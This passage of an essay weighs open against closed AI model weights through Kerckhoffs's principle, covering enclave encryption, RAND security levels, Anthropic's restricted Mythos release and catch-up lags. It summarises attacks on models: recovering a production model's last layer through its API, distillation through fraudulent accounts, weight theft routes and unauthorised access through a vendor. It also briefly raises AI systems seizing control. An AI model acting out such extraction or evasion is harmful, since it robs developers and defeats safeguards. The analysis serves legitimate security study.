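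Some of the companies that argue for openness also promote this kind of protection. Nvidia, which led the July 2026 letter, publishes a reference architecture that keeps the model encrypted until the hardware and software pass attestation. According to Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, neither the customer whose data the model processes nor the company running the machines should have access to unencrypted weights or model keys. Red Hat, another signatory, recommends in *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* that owners of proprietary models encrypt and sign the weights before distributing them, so that the package is unusable until it reaches an attested enclave. This is consistent with the letter, which makes only the weak claim about secrecy.

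Confidential computing is spreading but has gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, it protects weights in the main processor, in GPU memory and on the links between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown from encrypting the link between processor and GPU at under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and near zero for a 70-billion-parameter one. In June 2025, Anthropic described its own work as an early sketch in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*. Not all AI chips supported the technique, and Anthropic still relied on its computing providers for the physical security of their data centres.

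Of the three comparisons, the message fits best, but it leaves out the openness side's concern that outsiders should be able to check what they rely on. Outsiders don't rely on a general's dispatch to his own army, so they have no need to check it. Customers do rely on a model, and so do people affected by what the customers do with it. An audit of the loading program may show that the weights will not leak, but it doesn't show whether the model gives dangerous advice or has a hidden flaw. The weak claim, that secrecy gives up the benefit of outside scrutiny, therefore holds even if the weights are a message that their owner has encrypted perfectly.

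### When the customer is the adversary

A cipher does its job if only the correspondents, who have the key, can read the messages, and the enemy, who lacks it, cannot. An AI company has to worry about thieves, who closely resemble Kerckhoffs's enemy, and also about customers who want to use the model for harm. These customers have ordinary accounts, and when they send requests, the enclave decrypts the weights and computes their answers as it does for any other customer.

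Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, distinguish the traditional aim of security work, protecting a system from malicious outsiders, from the aim of safety work, preventing the system from harming the world around it. Kerckhoffs's principle belongs to security. The encryption scheme above can be perfectly secure in this sense even if a customer uses the model to plan a crime.

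In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) begin their discussion of misuse with the customer's bad intentions. They propose training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, and letting only vetted groups use the dangerous capabilities. They list the security of the weights separately, as a defence against theft. A shared secret cannot distinguish between users who all have it, so the provider has to tell them apart by who they are and what they ask for.

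If customers encrypt their requests so that only the enclave can read them, the provider can no longer check those requests for signs of misuse. To address this, Anthropic has suggested having the trusted loader run the model only after a safety classifier, a program that judges whether a request is harmful, has approved the request. The check would then happen inside the protected system.

One can still apply Kerckhoffs's principle to misuse by treating the safeguard as the thing under attack. Qi and colleagues defend research on circumventing safeguards on these grounds, arguing that a broken safeguard is a security failure even if the answers it lets through are too naive to be dangerous. On this view, a good safeguard should hold against a user who knows how it works, and Shah and colleagues suggest giving their own testers full knowledge of the safeguards. A developer could meet this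 standard for safeguards without publishing the weights.

### Knowing a system and holding it

Kerckhoffs's enemy can rebuild a captured cipher machine however he likes without gaining power over anyone else's. Someone who downloads a model's weights holds the model itself, and may have downloaded it in order to change it. Hendrycks, Henderson and colleagues write that people can modify open-weight models arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly. Premises W2 to W4 describe this loss of control. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which opposes open release only for the most capable systems, that person can also compress the model to run on cheaper machines and connect it to tools without the developer's knowledge.

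A programmer who has read a cipher's specification can build a working copy in a few days, so knowing the design is nearly as good as having the cipher. This isn't true of large models. Someone may know a model's architecture and much of its training method but lack the money to train one, while someone who has the weights may run the model every day with almost no idea why it behaves as it does. Kerckhoffs's principle requires a system to stay secure when an enemy knows how it works, but publishing weights also gives the enemy the working model.

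Advocates of openness can fairly reply that proper examination requires the weights themselves (premise O5). But Kerckhoffs never had to weigh the value of examination against the risk of misuse, because a hostile reader of his cipher manual could do no more harm than a friendly one.

### Is digital rights management a closer analogy?

Publishers use digital rights management (DRM) to control what buyers do with films, music, games and books. Usually the publisher encrypts a film and the buyer's player decrypts it, so the buyer has the encrypted film, the player and the key hidden inside the player. Encryption cannot keep the film from people who want to copy it, since they may be the same people who are allowed to watch it. Publishers therefore hide the key in hardened chips or deliberately tangled software, and often keep the design secret as well. The film industry let makers of DVD players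 use its scrambling system only under licences that kept the system secret. In 1999 programmers published a program that removed the scrambling.

A model that runs only on its developer's servers is easier to protect than a film with DRM. Customers receive the model's answers but never hold the device, the weights or the key, whereas a film's viewers have to receive the film itself. So not every closed-weight model is a case of DRM. A customer who collects enough answers may still be able to train an imitation.

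The analogy is close when a developer puts a closed-weight model on someone else's machine, a use Pattern Labs and Anthropic list for their scheme. MLCapsule, published in 2021, ran a provider's model in an isolated environment on the user's own device, according to *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026). In *Amulet* (2025), the user's device downloads the encrypted weights, obtains the key after attestation and decrypts the weights inside an enclave. The enclave then scrambles them and passes the scrambled version to the device's ordinary GPU for the heavy calculation. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) goes further, with a licence tied to the hardware so that a customer could not move the weights to another device.

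These systems give the adversary unlimited time alone with the machine. NVIDIA warns that its architecture does not protect against physical attacks or side channels, which are clues such as timing that leak from a running chip. *CloakLM* (2026) also warns that physical access can expose readable weights, even on chips with confidential computing. It responds by breaking up the weights and shuffling their layout in the GPU's memory. The paper calls this obfuscation and presents it as a complement to encryption. Saltzer and Schroeder's military readers used similar reasoning when they kept sound designs secret to make break-ins harder.

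SLIP shows that a developer can avoid this dependence on obscurity. Refael and colleagues split a model between a cheap, exposed machine that does most of the computing and a trusted machine that keeps a small part of the weights, which holds most of the model's value. Random noise hides the trusted machine's contribution. The paper assumes that the attacker has the exposed machine indefinitely, has full administrator rights on it and knows the whole protocol. In the experiments, fine-tuning the exposed part recovered only a limited share of the original performance. The protection depends on something the customer lacks, as a cipher's depends on its key. But the trusted machine has to take part in every answer, which adds delay and means the customer never has a model that works on its own.

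Open-weight models have no such lock, since their developers release the weights in readable form. DRM is still a good comparison for any safeguard that a developer trains into them, because the person the safeguard is meant to restrain owns the copy and the machine and can work on both in private.

The history of DRM therefore complicates both sides' arguments. It supports the openness side's suspicion of locked models on customers' machines, where one person who extracts the weights can share them with everyone. But it should also make that side doubt that safeguards inside published weights will hold. Defenders of withholding can use it to argue for keeping dangerous models on the developer's own servers, but a company that also installs those models on customers' premises takes on some of the film industry's problem. Because the same encryption can protect a dangerous model or a merely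 expensive one, defenders should also expect questions about motive. Publishers built DRM to protect sales, and Refael and colleagues justify SLIP as protection for intellectual property.

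## Do weights have the qualities that make a good key?

Weights may be closest to a message, but a developer might still hope to guard them the way cryptographers guard a key. Kerckhoffs asked for a key that people could remember and change at will. Modern cryptographers also want the key to be random, and they want a cipher that can use it repeatedly without revealing it. The table compares a 256-bit key, the longest that AES accepts, with the weights of a hypothetical trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter.

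| Quality | A 256-bit key | A trillion weights at 8 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 32 bytes | 1 terabyte, about 31 billion times as long |
| Randomness | Random; only the exact value works | Shaped by training; many different values work |
| Cost of replacement | A fraction of a second of computing | A training run costing millions of dollars or more |
| Revocation after a leak | The old key opens no new messages | The leaked copy works as well as before |
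| Machines that hold the secret | As few as two | Every machine that trains or runs the model |
| What use reveals | Nothing useful, if the cipher is sound | Much of what the model can do, and some facts about its structure |

### Length and randomness

A 256-bit key fits on a slip of paper as 64 characters. Copying a terabyte of weights takes about 2.2 hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, or 93 days if the developer limits outgoing traffic to one megabit per second. In this respect weights are easier to guard than a key, because a large file takes time to move and someone may notice. The advantage shrinks for smaller models and for weights stored at lower precision. Production models typically use 4 or 8 bits per weight, according to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), and copying a model at 4 bits takes half as long as at 8.

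A key's length protects it from guessing. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so nobody can find it by trying them. Nobody tries to guess a model's weights, so their length adds no protection of that kind, and it makes them impossible for people to memorize. SLIP, which keeps the most valuable part of a model on a trusted machine, is in effect an attempt to make the secret shorter. Refael and colleagues measure its success partly by how small a fraction of the parameters the trusted machine has to hold.

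A codebreaker also has to find a key exactly, because with a good cipher, a key that is wrong by a single bit turns the message into gibberish. But a model whose weights are all slightly wrong may work almost as well as the original, which is why developers can round them to 4 bits. Different weights can even produce identical answers, for example if someone multiplies the last layer of a model by a suitable matrix and undoes the change in the earlier layers. Carlini and colleagues show that, for this reason, nobody can work out the exact last layer of a typical language model from its answers alone.

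A rival who wants a model's abilities doesn't need that model's weights. Any weights that work about as well will do, and the rival may be able to get them by training its own model. Ciphers don't have this problem, because no other key works nearly as well as the right one.

### Changing the secret after a leak

Making a new key takes almost no computing, but making new weights takes a training run. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the US research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, and analysts have estimated the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Even at $5.6 million per run, a developer that replaced its weights monthly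 would spend about $67 million a year.

Paying to train a new model would not revoke the stolen weights either. Once correspondents switch keys, the old key cannot decrypt new messages, but a thief can keep running stolen weights. The closest parallel in cryptography is traffic that an enemy recorded before the key changed. A new key does not make those messages secret again, and a new model likewise recovers none of what was lost with the weights.

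A cipher key may sit on only two devices, but every machine that runs a model needs the same weights, so a leak from any of them exposes the whole secret. One copy of the trillion-parameter model would fill at least six chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, and a developer with many customers runs many copies at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an earlier RAND study that identified five settings in which developers must protect weights: training, research, internal use, a public service, and installation on a customer's premises. Each setting has its own staff and machines.

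### What a model's answers reveal

A thief has to get past the developer's defences to copy a file, but people can also learn about a model by sending it requests as any customer would. Refael and colleagues point out that this kind of extraction can affect a model on even the most secure machine, because it exploits the intended use of the service.

Carlini and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested how much a production model gives away. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it first condenses the text so far into a list of *h* numbers. The last layer, a matrix of weights **W**, then turns this list into one score for each of the *l* tokens in the model's vocabulary:

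scores = **W** · *g*(text)

Here *g* stands for everything the model does before the last layer. The model's width, *h*, is much smaller than *l*. In the largest version of LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, *h* is 8,192 and *l* is 32,000. The model computes every list of scores by multiplying a shorter list by the same matrix, **W**, so the scores follow a pattern that depends on *h* and **W**.

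With OpenAI's permission, the researchers used this regularity to study five of its models in 2024. Finding the width of ada, one of the smaller ones, cost about $1, and recovering its whole last layer cost $4. For babbage, which is twice as wide, the costs were $2 and $12. In both cases they recovered **W** multiplied by an unknown matrix, the unavoidable ambiguity described above. For two versions of GPT-3.5 they determined only the width, for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the last layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed that all the widths were right and asked the researchers not to publish those of GPT-3.5. The researchers then deleted the data.

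The last layer is a small part of a model, holding about 262 million of the 65 billion parameters (0.4%) in the largest LLaMA. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the earlier layers, because those are not simple multiplications. They also saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing the last one. Researchers had previously recovered complete networks from their answers, but only small ones of a simple type. On this evidence, customers cannot reconstruct a large model's weights by asking it questions.

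A leak of that size would still alarm a cipher's designers. Losing 0.4% of a 256-bit key means losing one bit, which only halves the number of keys to try, but a modern cipher should not leak even that one bit in ordinary use.

The leak depended on optional features that let customers see and adjust the scores behind an answer. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Some of these features had legitimate uses, so honest customers also lost something when the leak was closed. The researchers also proposed a defence that would plainly have been obscurity, in which a provider adds meaningless numbers to the last layer so that the model looks wider than it is.

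The episode also bears on whether outsiders need the weights to examine a model (O5 against W6). The researchers found a flaw through the ordinary interface, and another group found it independently at about the same time. The providers could repair it for all their customers at once. The episode supports the claim that outsiders find what a developer's own staff miss (O4), and it shows that they don't need the weights to find some flaws. But this flaw was in the interface, which outsiders can see, so we can't infer from it whether they could find a fault inside the model itself the same way.

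### Distillation as a leak

Someone who wants only a model's abilities can copy some of them without obtaining its weights, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and the second model ends up with different weights. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distillation becomes a leak when a competitor does it without permission.

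Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models, has made three sets of allegations about this in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers about Alibaba. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the letter described 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

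The figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from September, are much larger:

- Alibaba: over 151 million exchanges between May and July
- Moonshot: over 23 million in the same months
- DeepSeek: over 12.1 million in 14 days of July
- Zhipu, which sells its models abroad as Z.ai: over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July
- Xiaomi: over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April

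The report also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude, and MiniMax of secretly running a service that resold access to American models.

These totals measure traffic, and how much of it went into training is unclear. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from their own models. It found that Moonshot kept at least some of those exchanges. The June and September figures for Alibaba also cover overlapping periods, so they can't simply be added together.

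Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, account data and, in some of the February cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic made the accusation and also holds the logs. Just Security, an online forum on security policy, reports that OpenAI independently told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest answers. That makes the general pattern more credible, though OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek.

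The public replies have disputed Anthropic's motives more than its figures. The three companies accused in February had not answered publicly when TechInformed, a technology news site, reported the story. Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, by the time its article appeared on 25 June. That article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that distillation is common across the industry. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common but objects to the false accounts and the use of its answers without permission.

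If the allegations are broadly right, how much leaked? In his July reply on open-weight models, published by Anthropic, Amodei wrote that distillation needs much less computing than training from scratch, but that it would not give China models equal or superior to America's. Anthropic also reports from its own research that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects, and that the safeguards around Claude do not carry over to the distilled model. If that is right, the comparison with a key fails in a way that matters for safety, because others can acquire the protected abilities without obtaining the weights.

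Anthropic's countermeasures show how far a developer can slow this copying. Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full text. The company also blocks suspicious requests, bans accounts and sometimes asks users to prove their identity. After it banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second pool of accounts. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cyber abilities of Claude Fable, the most capable Claude model available to the public, after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

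Anthropic saw no attempts against its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the general public. Restricting access therefore does reduce the leak, but a company that sells a model's answers can restrict access only so far. Others can use those answers to imitate the model, and banning customers does not recover the answers they have already collected.

### Weights, know-how and the design secret

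Closed-model developers also keep secret their knowledge of how to build a good model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the components of this knowledge algorithmic insights, which they define as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples include new architectures, ways of cleaning training data, cheap methods of improving a model after its main training, and ways of running it faster. Their report draws on a literature review and on a workshop and interviews with 20 specialists in AI and security.

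It concludes that insights are much harder to guard than weights. A developer can keep weights on a few servers and off its employees' laptops, but insights exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and many staff need them to do their work. Some of the most valuable insights are also short. Workshop participants said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which modern language models are built on, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Weights are slow to copy because they are large, but size doesn't protect an idea that can be explained in a conversation.

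Outsiders can also learn some hidden facts about a model by observing the product. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's architecture and size, citing competition and safety. Carlini and colleagues interpreted the safety reason to mean that a model is easier to attack when attackers know more about it, which is close to the reasoning that Saltzer and Schroeder warned against. Carlini's team found one such fact, the width, for the older GPT-3.5 for no more than $800, but nearly all of that model's weights stayed out of reach.

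The RAND report's main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At the lower levels of protection, developers would share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At the highest level, meant to resist the most capable states, staff could work on at most one of the most sensitive areas, and the developer might restrict their travel and house them on site. Participants disagreed about whether such measures would be worth the harm to research.

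Insights therefore resemble a cipher's secret design more closely than weights do. They explain how the system works, many people have to know them, and nobody can replace them after a leak. Other researchers may also discover them independently, so the secret can lose its value without anyone stealing it. Premise O2, that weights are part of a model's workings, would be much more convincing if it were about know-how. The two overlap somewhat, though, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that someone who obtains a model's weights can learn some of the techniques behind them.

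The two secrets are also useful to a thief in different ways. Stolen weights let the thief immediately run and modify one model. A stolen insight can help the thief build many models, but only with the necessary chips, data and engineers. An insight can be very valuable because better methods reduce the computing a developer needs. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, so a developer whose methods were two years ahead of a rival's would need about an eighth of the computing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who count distillation among algorithmic improvements, give DeepSeek as an example. Public reports suggest that its models matched leading American ones on several tests with about a tenth of the computing, partly because of better algorithms.

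A developer that keeps its methods secret to stay ahead of competitors is not necessarily relying on obscurity for safety, but it is if its safety case assumes that nobody else will learn how to build an equivalent model. Premise W5, that withholding keeps a dangerous ability from likely attackers for long enough to matter, includes that assumption. Guarding the weights file well would satisfy only the part of W5 that concerns theft. The rest depends on the cost of chips and training, which is not secret, and on know-how, which is the kind of secret Kerckhoffs advised armies not to trust.

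## How well, and for how long, can weights be kept secret?

Premise W5 requires that withholding weights keep a dangerous ability from likely attackers for long enough to matter. How long it does so depends on how well developers guard the weights and how soon other companies train equally capable models. By most estimates, other companies catch up in months.

### RAND's security levels

Discussions of weight theft often use terms from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and five co-authors. The researchers interviewed 32 specialists, including national security officials and security staff at AI companies. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and compiled 38 ways an attacker might get closer to a model's weights, from cracking passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They estimated how feasible each method was for each class, and described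 the security level (SL) a developer would need against each class.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Basic encryption of the weights; a log of who used them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups and disloyal employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
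| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they rank highest | Weights that are not serving customers stay on a network with no outside connection; eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it, and the cost rises steeply towards the top. RAND warns that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. A developer may spend heavily on securing its main servers and still lose the weights through a poorly guarded copy elsewhere. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, which would fall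 short of SL2.

RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5. Off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and a model that serves the public has to be online. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed that no system would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which could stretch the time needed to copy a terabyte from hours to months. Some called these limits an extremely useful defence with little disruption to legitimate work, while others expected them to fail against thieves and severely harm ordinary users.

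At SL4, RAND also advises developers to designate some details of their weight security as sensitive. SL4 requires four independent layers of defence, so this secrecy is an extra obstacle, which Kerckhoffs's principle allows.

### What one developer says about its security

Anthropic publishes security goals and grades itself against them. In the part of its Frontier Safety Roadmap dated February 2026, it wrote that it hoped and expected its measures to keep its models "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights," but it declined to promise a particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. The roadmap does not place the company on RAND's scale, and parts of the public version are redacted, partly to avoid revealing too much to attackers about current protections. Anthropic's employees and board can read the full text, but outsiders have to rely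 on the company's own account.

Anthropic's advice to the industry is more demanding than its own commitments. The blogger Zvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the 2026 version of the company's safety policy names SL4 in its recommendations for all developers and recommends protection against insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations in the policy that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

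Anthropic has also begun to explore the isolation that RAND describes at SL5, because it may one day be a target for the world's best-resourced attackers. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company was sceptical in May 2026, after early discussions, that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments, mainly to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and had put less effort into the physical security they would require. It planned to run some of its models in isolated environments "in the near future." A broader programme to harden its internal systems has a target date of July 2027. By its own account, Anthropic was already offering models that it considered dangerous in the wrong hands while its most demanding protections against theft were still largely under construction.

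### Stolen weights and borrowed access

By 2024, RAND had identified one definite case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently. It cited news reports about Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and about a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had intended LLaMA for researchers it approved, but it could not recover the copies once they were circulating online.

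In 2026 the press does not appear to have reported a confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights, but this is weak reassurance. RAND points out that the most advanced intruders usually go unnoticed for years, and many of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a regulatory framework that counts unauthorised copying of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident". If governments required developers to report every such incident, an absence of reports would be stronger evidence that no weights had been stolen, though developers can report only the thefts they notice.

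The best-documented breach of 2026 involved unauthorised use of a service. Anthropic had offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release. Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) adds that they kept using it regularly, though not for cybersecurity. In CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company was looking into a report of access through an outside vendor's systems and had detected no compromise of its own.

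Nothing in these reports suggests that the group obtained the weights. Access control still failed on the first day, for a model that Anthropic had singled out as dangerous. But a provider that finds an intruder can close the account and study the logs to see what the intruder did, neither of which is possible for a developer whose weights have leaked.

Two months later the US government issued an export control order suspending access to Anthropic's newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including Cisco and the security firm Dragos, kept the preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. No government could have enforced such an order on weights that people had already downloaded, so the order is good evidence for W2, the premise that a developer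 can cut users off. The order also gave the openness side an example, since a public body responsible for defence lost a tool because of a decision made in another country.

### How long before others catch up

Secrecy can also stop protecting a model's capabilities even if no one steals the weights, because a rival needs only a model that can do the same things. Distillation and leaked research methods can both help rivals build one sooner.

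Several people and organisations estimated in 2026 how long catching up takes:

- Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported in May that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January.
- The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months in July.
- Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, gave a figure of about six months, which he said had held for several years and would probably continue to hold.
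- Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, wrote in April of a delay of 6 to 18 months.
- Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other AI companies would have models in the class of Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.

These figures measure somewhat different things. Lambert counts from when an ability exists inside a closed lab, which may be well before customers see it. Anthropic's prediction covers companies that keep their weights closed as well as those that publish them. Epoch's average would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, in early August. The institute's range would end in early November, and Lambert's in October 2027.

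An average lag is also a poor guide to any one ability. Lambert expects the best open-weight models to fall further behind in general ability but is more optimistic that they can stay close in coding, where developers can learn a lot from public data. He guesses that coding skill accounts for most of a model's cybersecurity skill, so hacking ability could spread sooner than other abilities. The UK institute's figure doesn't clearly support that guess, since its lag on cyber tasks is no shorter than Epoch's general lag.

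Secrecy also ends gradually rather than on a single date, because anyone can download the published weights of a very large model but few people can run them. Lambert roughly estimated that a model with 8 trillion parameters would need about 100 high-end chips, costing about $10,000 a day. He concluded that such a release would strengthen the best attackers without arming "every teenager connected to the internet." On his figures, a week's use would cost about $70,000, which would deter a hobbyist but probably not a criminal syndicate or a state. Among RAND's classes of attacker, secrecy therefore ends first for the well-funded ones, who are also the most able to steal the weights before they are published.

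### Is a delay of months worth having?

A critic of withholding can argue that protection lasting only a few months is no protection. Kerckhoffs rejected a similar argument for short-lived ciphers. Once an equivalent open-weight model exists, attackers have the same abilities permanently. Meanwhile, the developer's secrecy has kept outside researchers away from the model, and anyone who relied on the secret is no better prepared.

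A secret sometimes has to last only until someone has acted on it. For example, an order to attack at dawn can safely become public at noon. A model's dangerous abilities don't go out of date in this way, so keeping the weights secret for a while helps only if defenders use the time to make lasting changes. Software flaws are a favourable case, because a repaired flaw stays repaired after attackers get the model that could have found it. A developer that withholds a model to give defenders this time is planning for the secret to get out, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. The developer departs from the principle if it, or a government relying on it, treats the delay itself as the defence and does little with the time.

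Alexander thinks the months matter most for the danger that AI systems themselves might seize control. In his view, if companies had aligned their closed models and only the open ones were dangerous, the closed models would have about six months to warn people and help them prepare. That is a big assumption, since he also says that nobody currently knows how to align AI.

He reasons differently about criminals. He expects AI to make attacks slightly worse before it makes them catastrophic, and expects governments to react strongly to the first small disaster. He therefore stays neutral on open weights and would not put political effort into banning them in advance. His argument depends on a small disaster coming first as a warning, which would not happen if AI improved so quickly that nobody attempted an attack while its help was still modest. He acknowledges that this could happen with biological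 weapons because attempts are so rare.

Lambert, who builds and defends open models, calls the delay "a total blessing," because it lets people watch what the most advanced systems can do while a useful open ecosystem survives. He opposes using Mythos Preview as an argument against open weights in general. He thinks nobody yet knew how dangerous the model was, or how quickly open models would match its skills. He also thinks the world's dependence on one private company to judge the security of essential infrastructure is untenable. He argues that open models of nearly the same ability would make the danger easier to assess.

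He and Alexander therefore both value the interval, though neither wants a general ban on open weights. Lambert also asked how much people could fix in the most important software with months of private access, and what they would never fix. Anthropic's restricted release provides part of the answer.

### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

Anthropic (2026) wrote in its launch statement that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave Claude Mythos to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything comparable. Participants included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia. Three months later, Microsoft and Nvidia led the open letter in favour of open weights. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude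 Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, published on the day of the launch, the software developer Willison (2026) accepted Anthropic's case that the industry needed time to prepare.

Anthropic keeps the weights of all its Claude models closed. In this case it also withheld the service from almost everyone, because it thought no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. It intended to offer models of this class to the public once it had those safeguards.

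Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with a previous Claude model.

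Anthropic had also pointed Mythos Preview at more than 1,000 open-source projects, where the results show how much slower repair is than discovery:

- The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.
- Outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found 1,587 to be real and confirmed the severity of 1,094.
- At that rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would prove to be real flaws of high or critical severity.
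- Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain the software, some without checking them first because the maintainers had asked for that.
- Maintainers had patched 75.

So maintainers had fixed about 14% of the serious flaws reported to them, or about 2% of the number that Anthropic expected to be real. Anthropic said the count was low partly because it was still early in the 90 days that finders customarily allow for repairs, and because some maintainers patch without announcing it. But it also conceded that the low number reflected a real problem. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, many maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

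By then Anthropic had been scanning these projects for a few months, since before it announced the model. The shortage now appears to be of people to check and repair code, and adding more of them would probably help more than a longer delay. Another of Anthropic's figures supports this. Over three weeks, business customers used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the faster pace largely to these companies fixing their own code. Some of the defensive gain therefore did not require a secret model.

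All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the model. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the number of flaws found but objected that almost none had been patched, found something "fishy" in the data, and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. He also denied that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's own count largely supports his point about patching in open-source software, although he does not mention Firefox and other software whose flaws partners fixed themselves. Anthropic has some outside support on the comparison with other models. It cites the UK AI Security Institute, which reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks, and two academic benchmarks, whose development Anthropic had supported.

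Anthropic says it is withholding details because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Security researchers accept that reason for a limited time, and Anthropic promises much more detail once users have installed the patches. Until then, outsiders cannot properly check the evidence that the restricted release is working.

In June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to Mythos Preview, including operators of power, water and health systems, provided each met its security requirements. It said its help would shift from finding flaws towards disclosing and fixing them, and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. Withholding a model to buy time does the most good if many defenders can use it in the meantime, but each organisation admitted brings its own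 staff, accounts and contractors. Unauthorised users had reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor when only 50 organisations had access.

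## Do the safeguards of closed models rely on obscurity?

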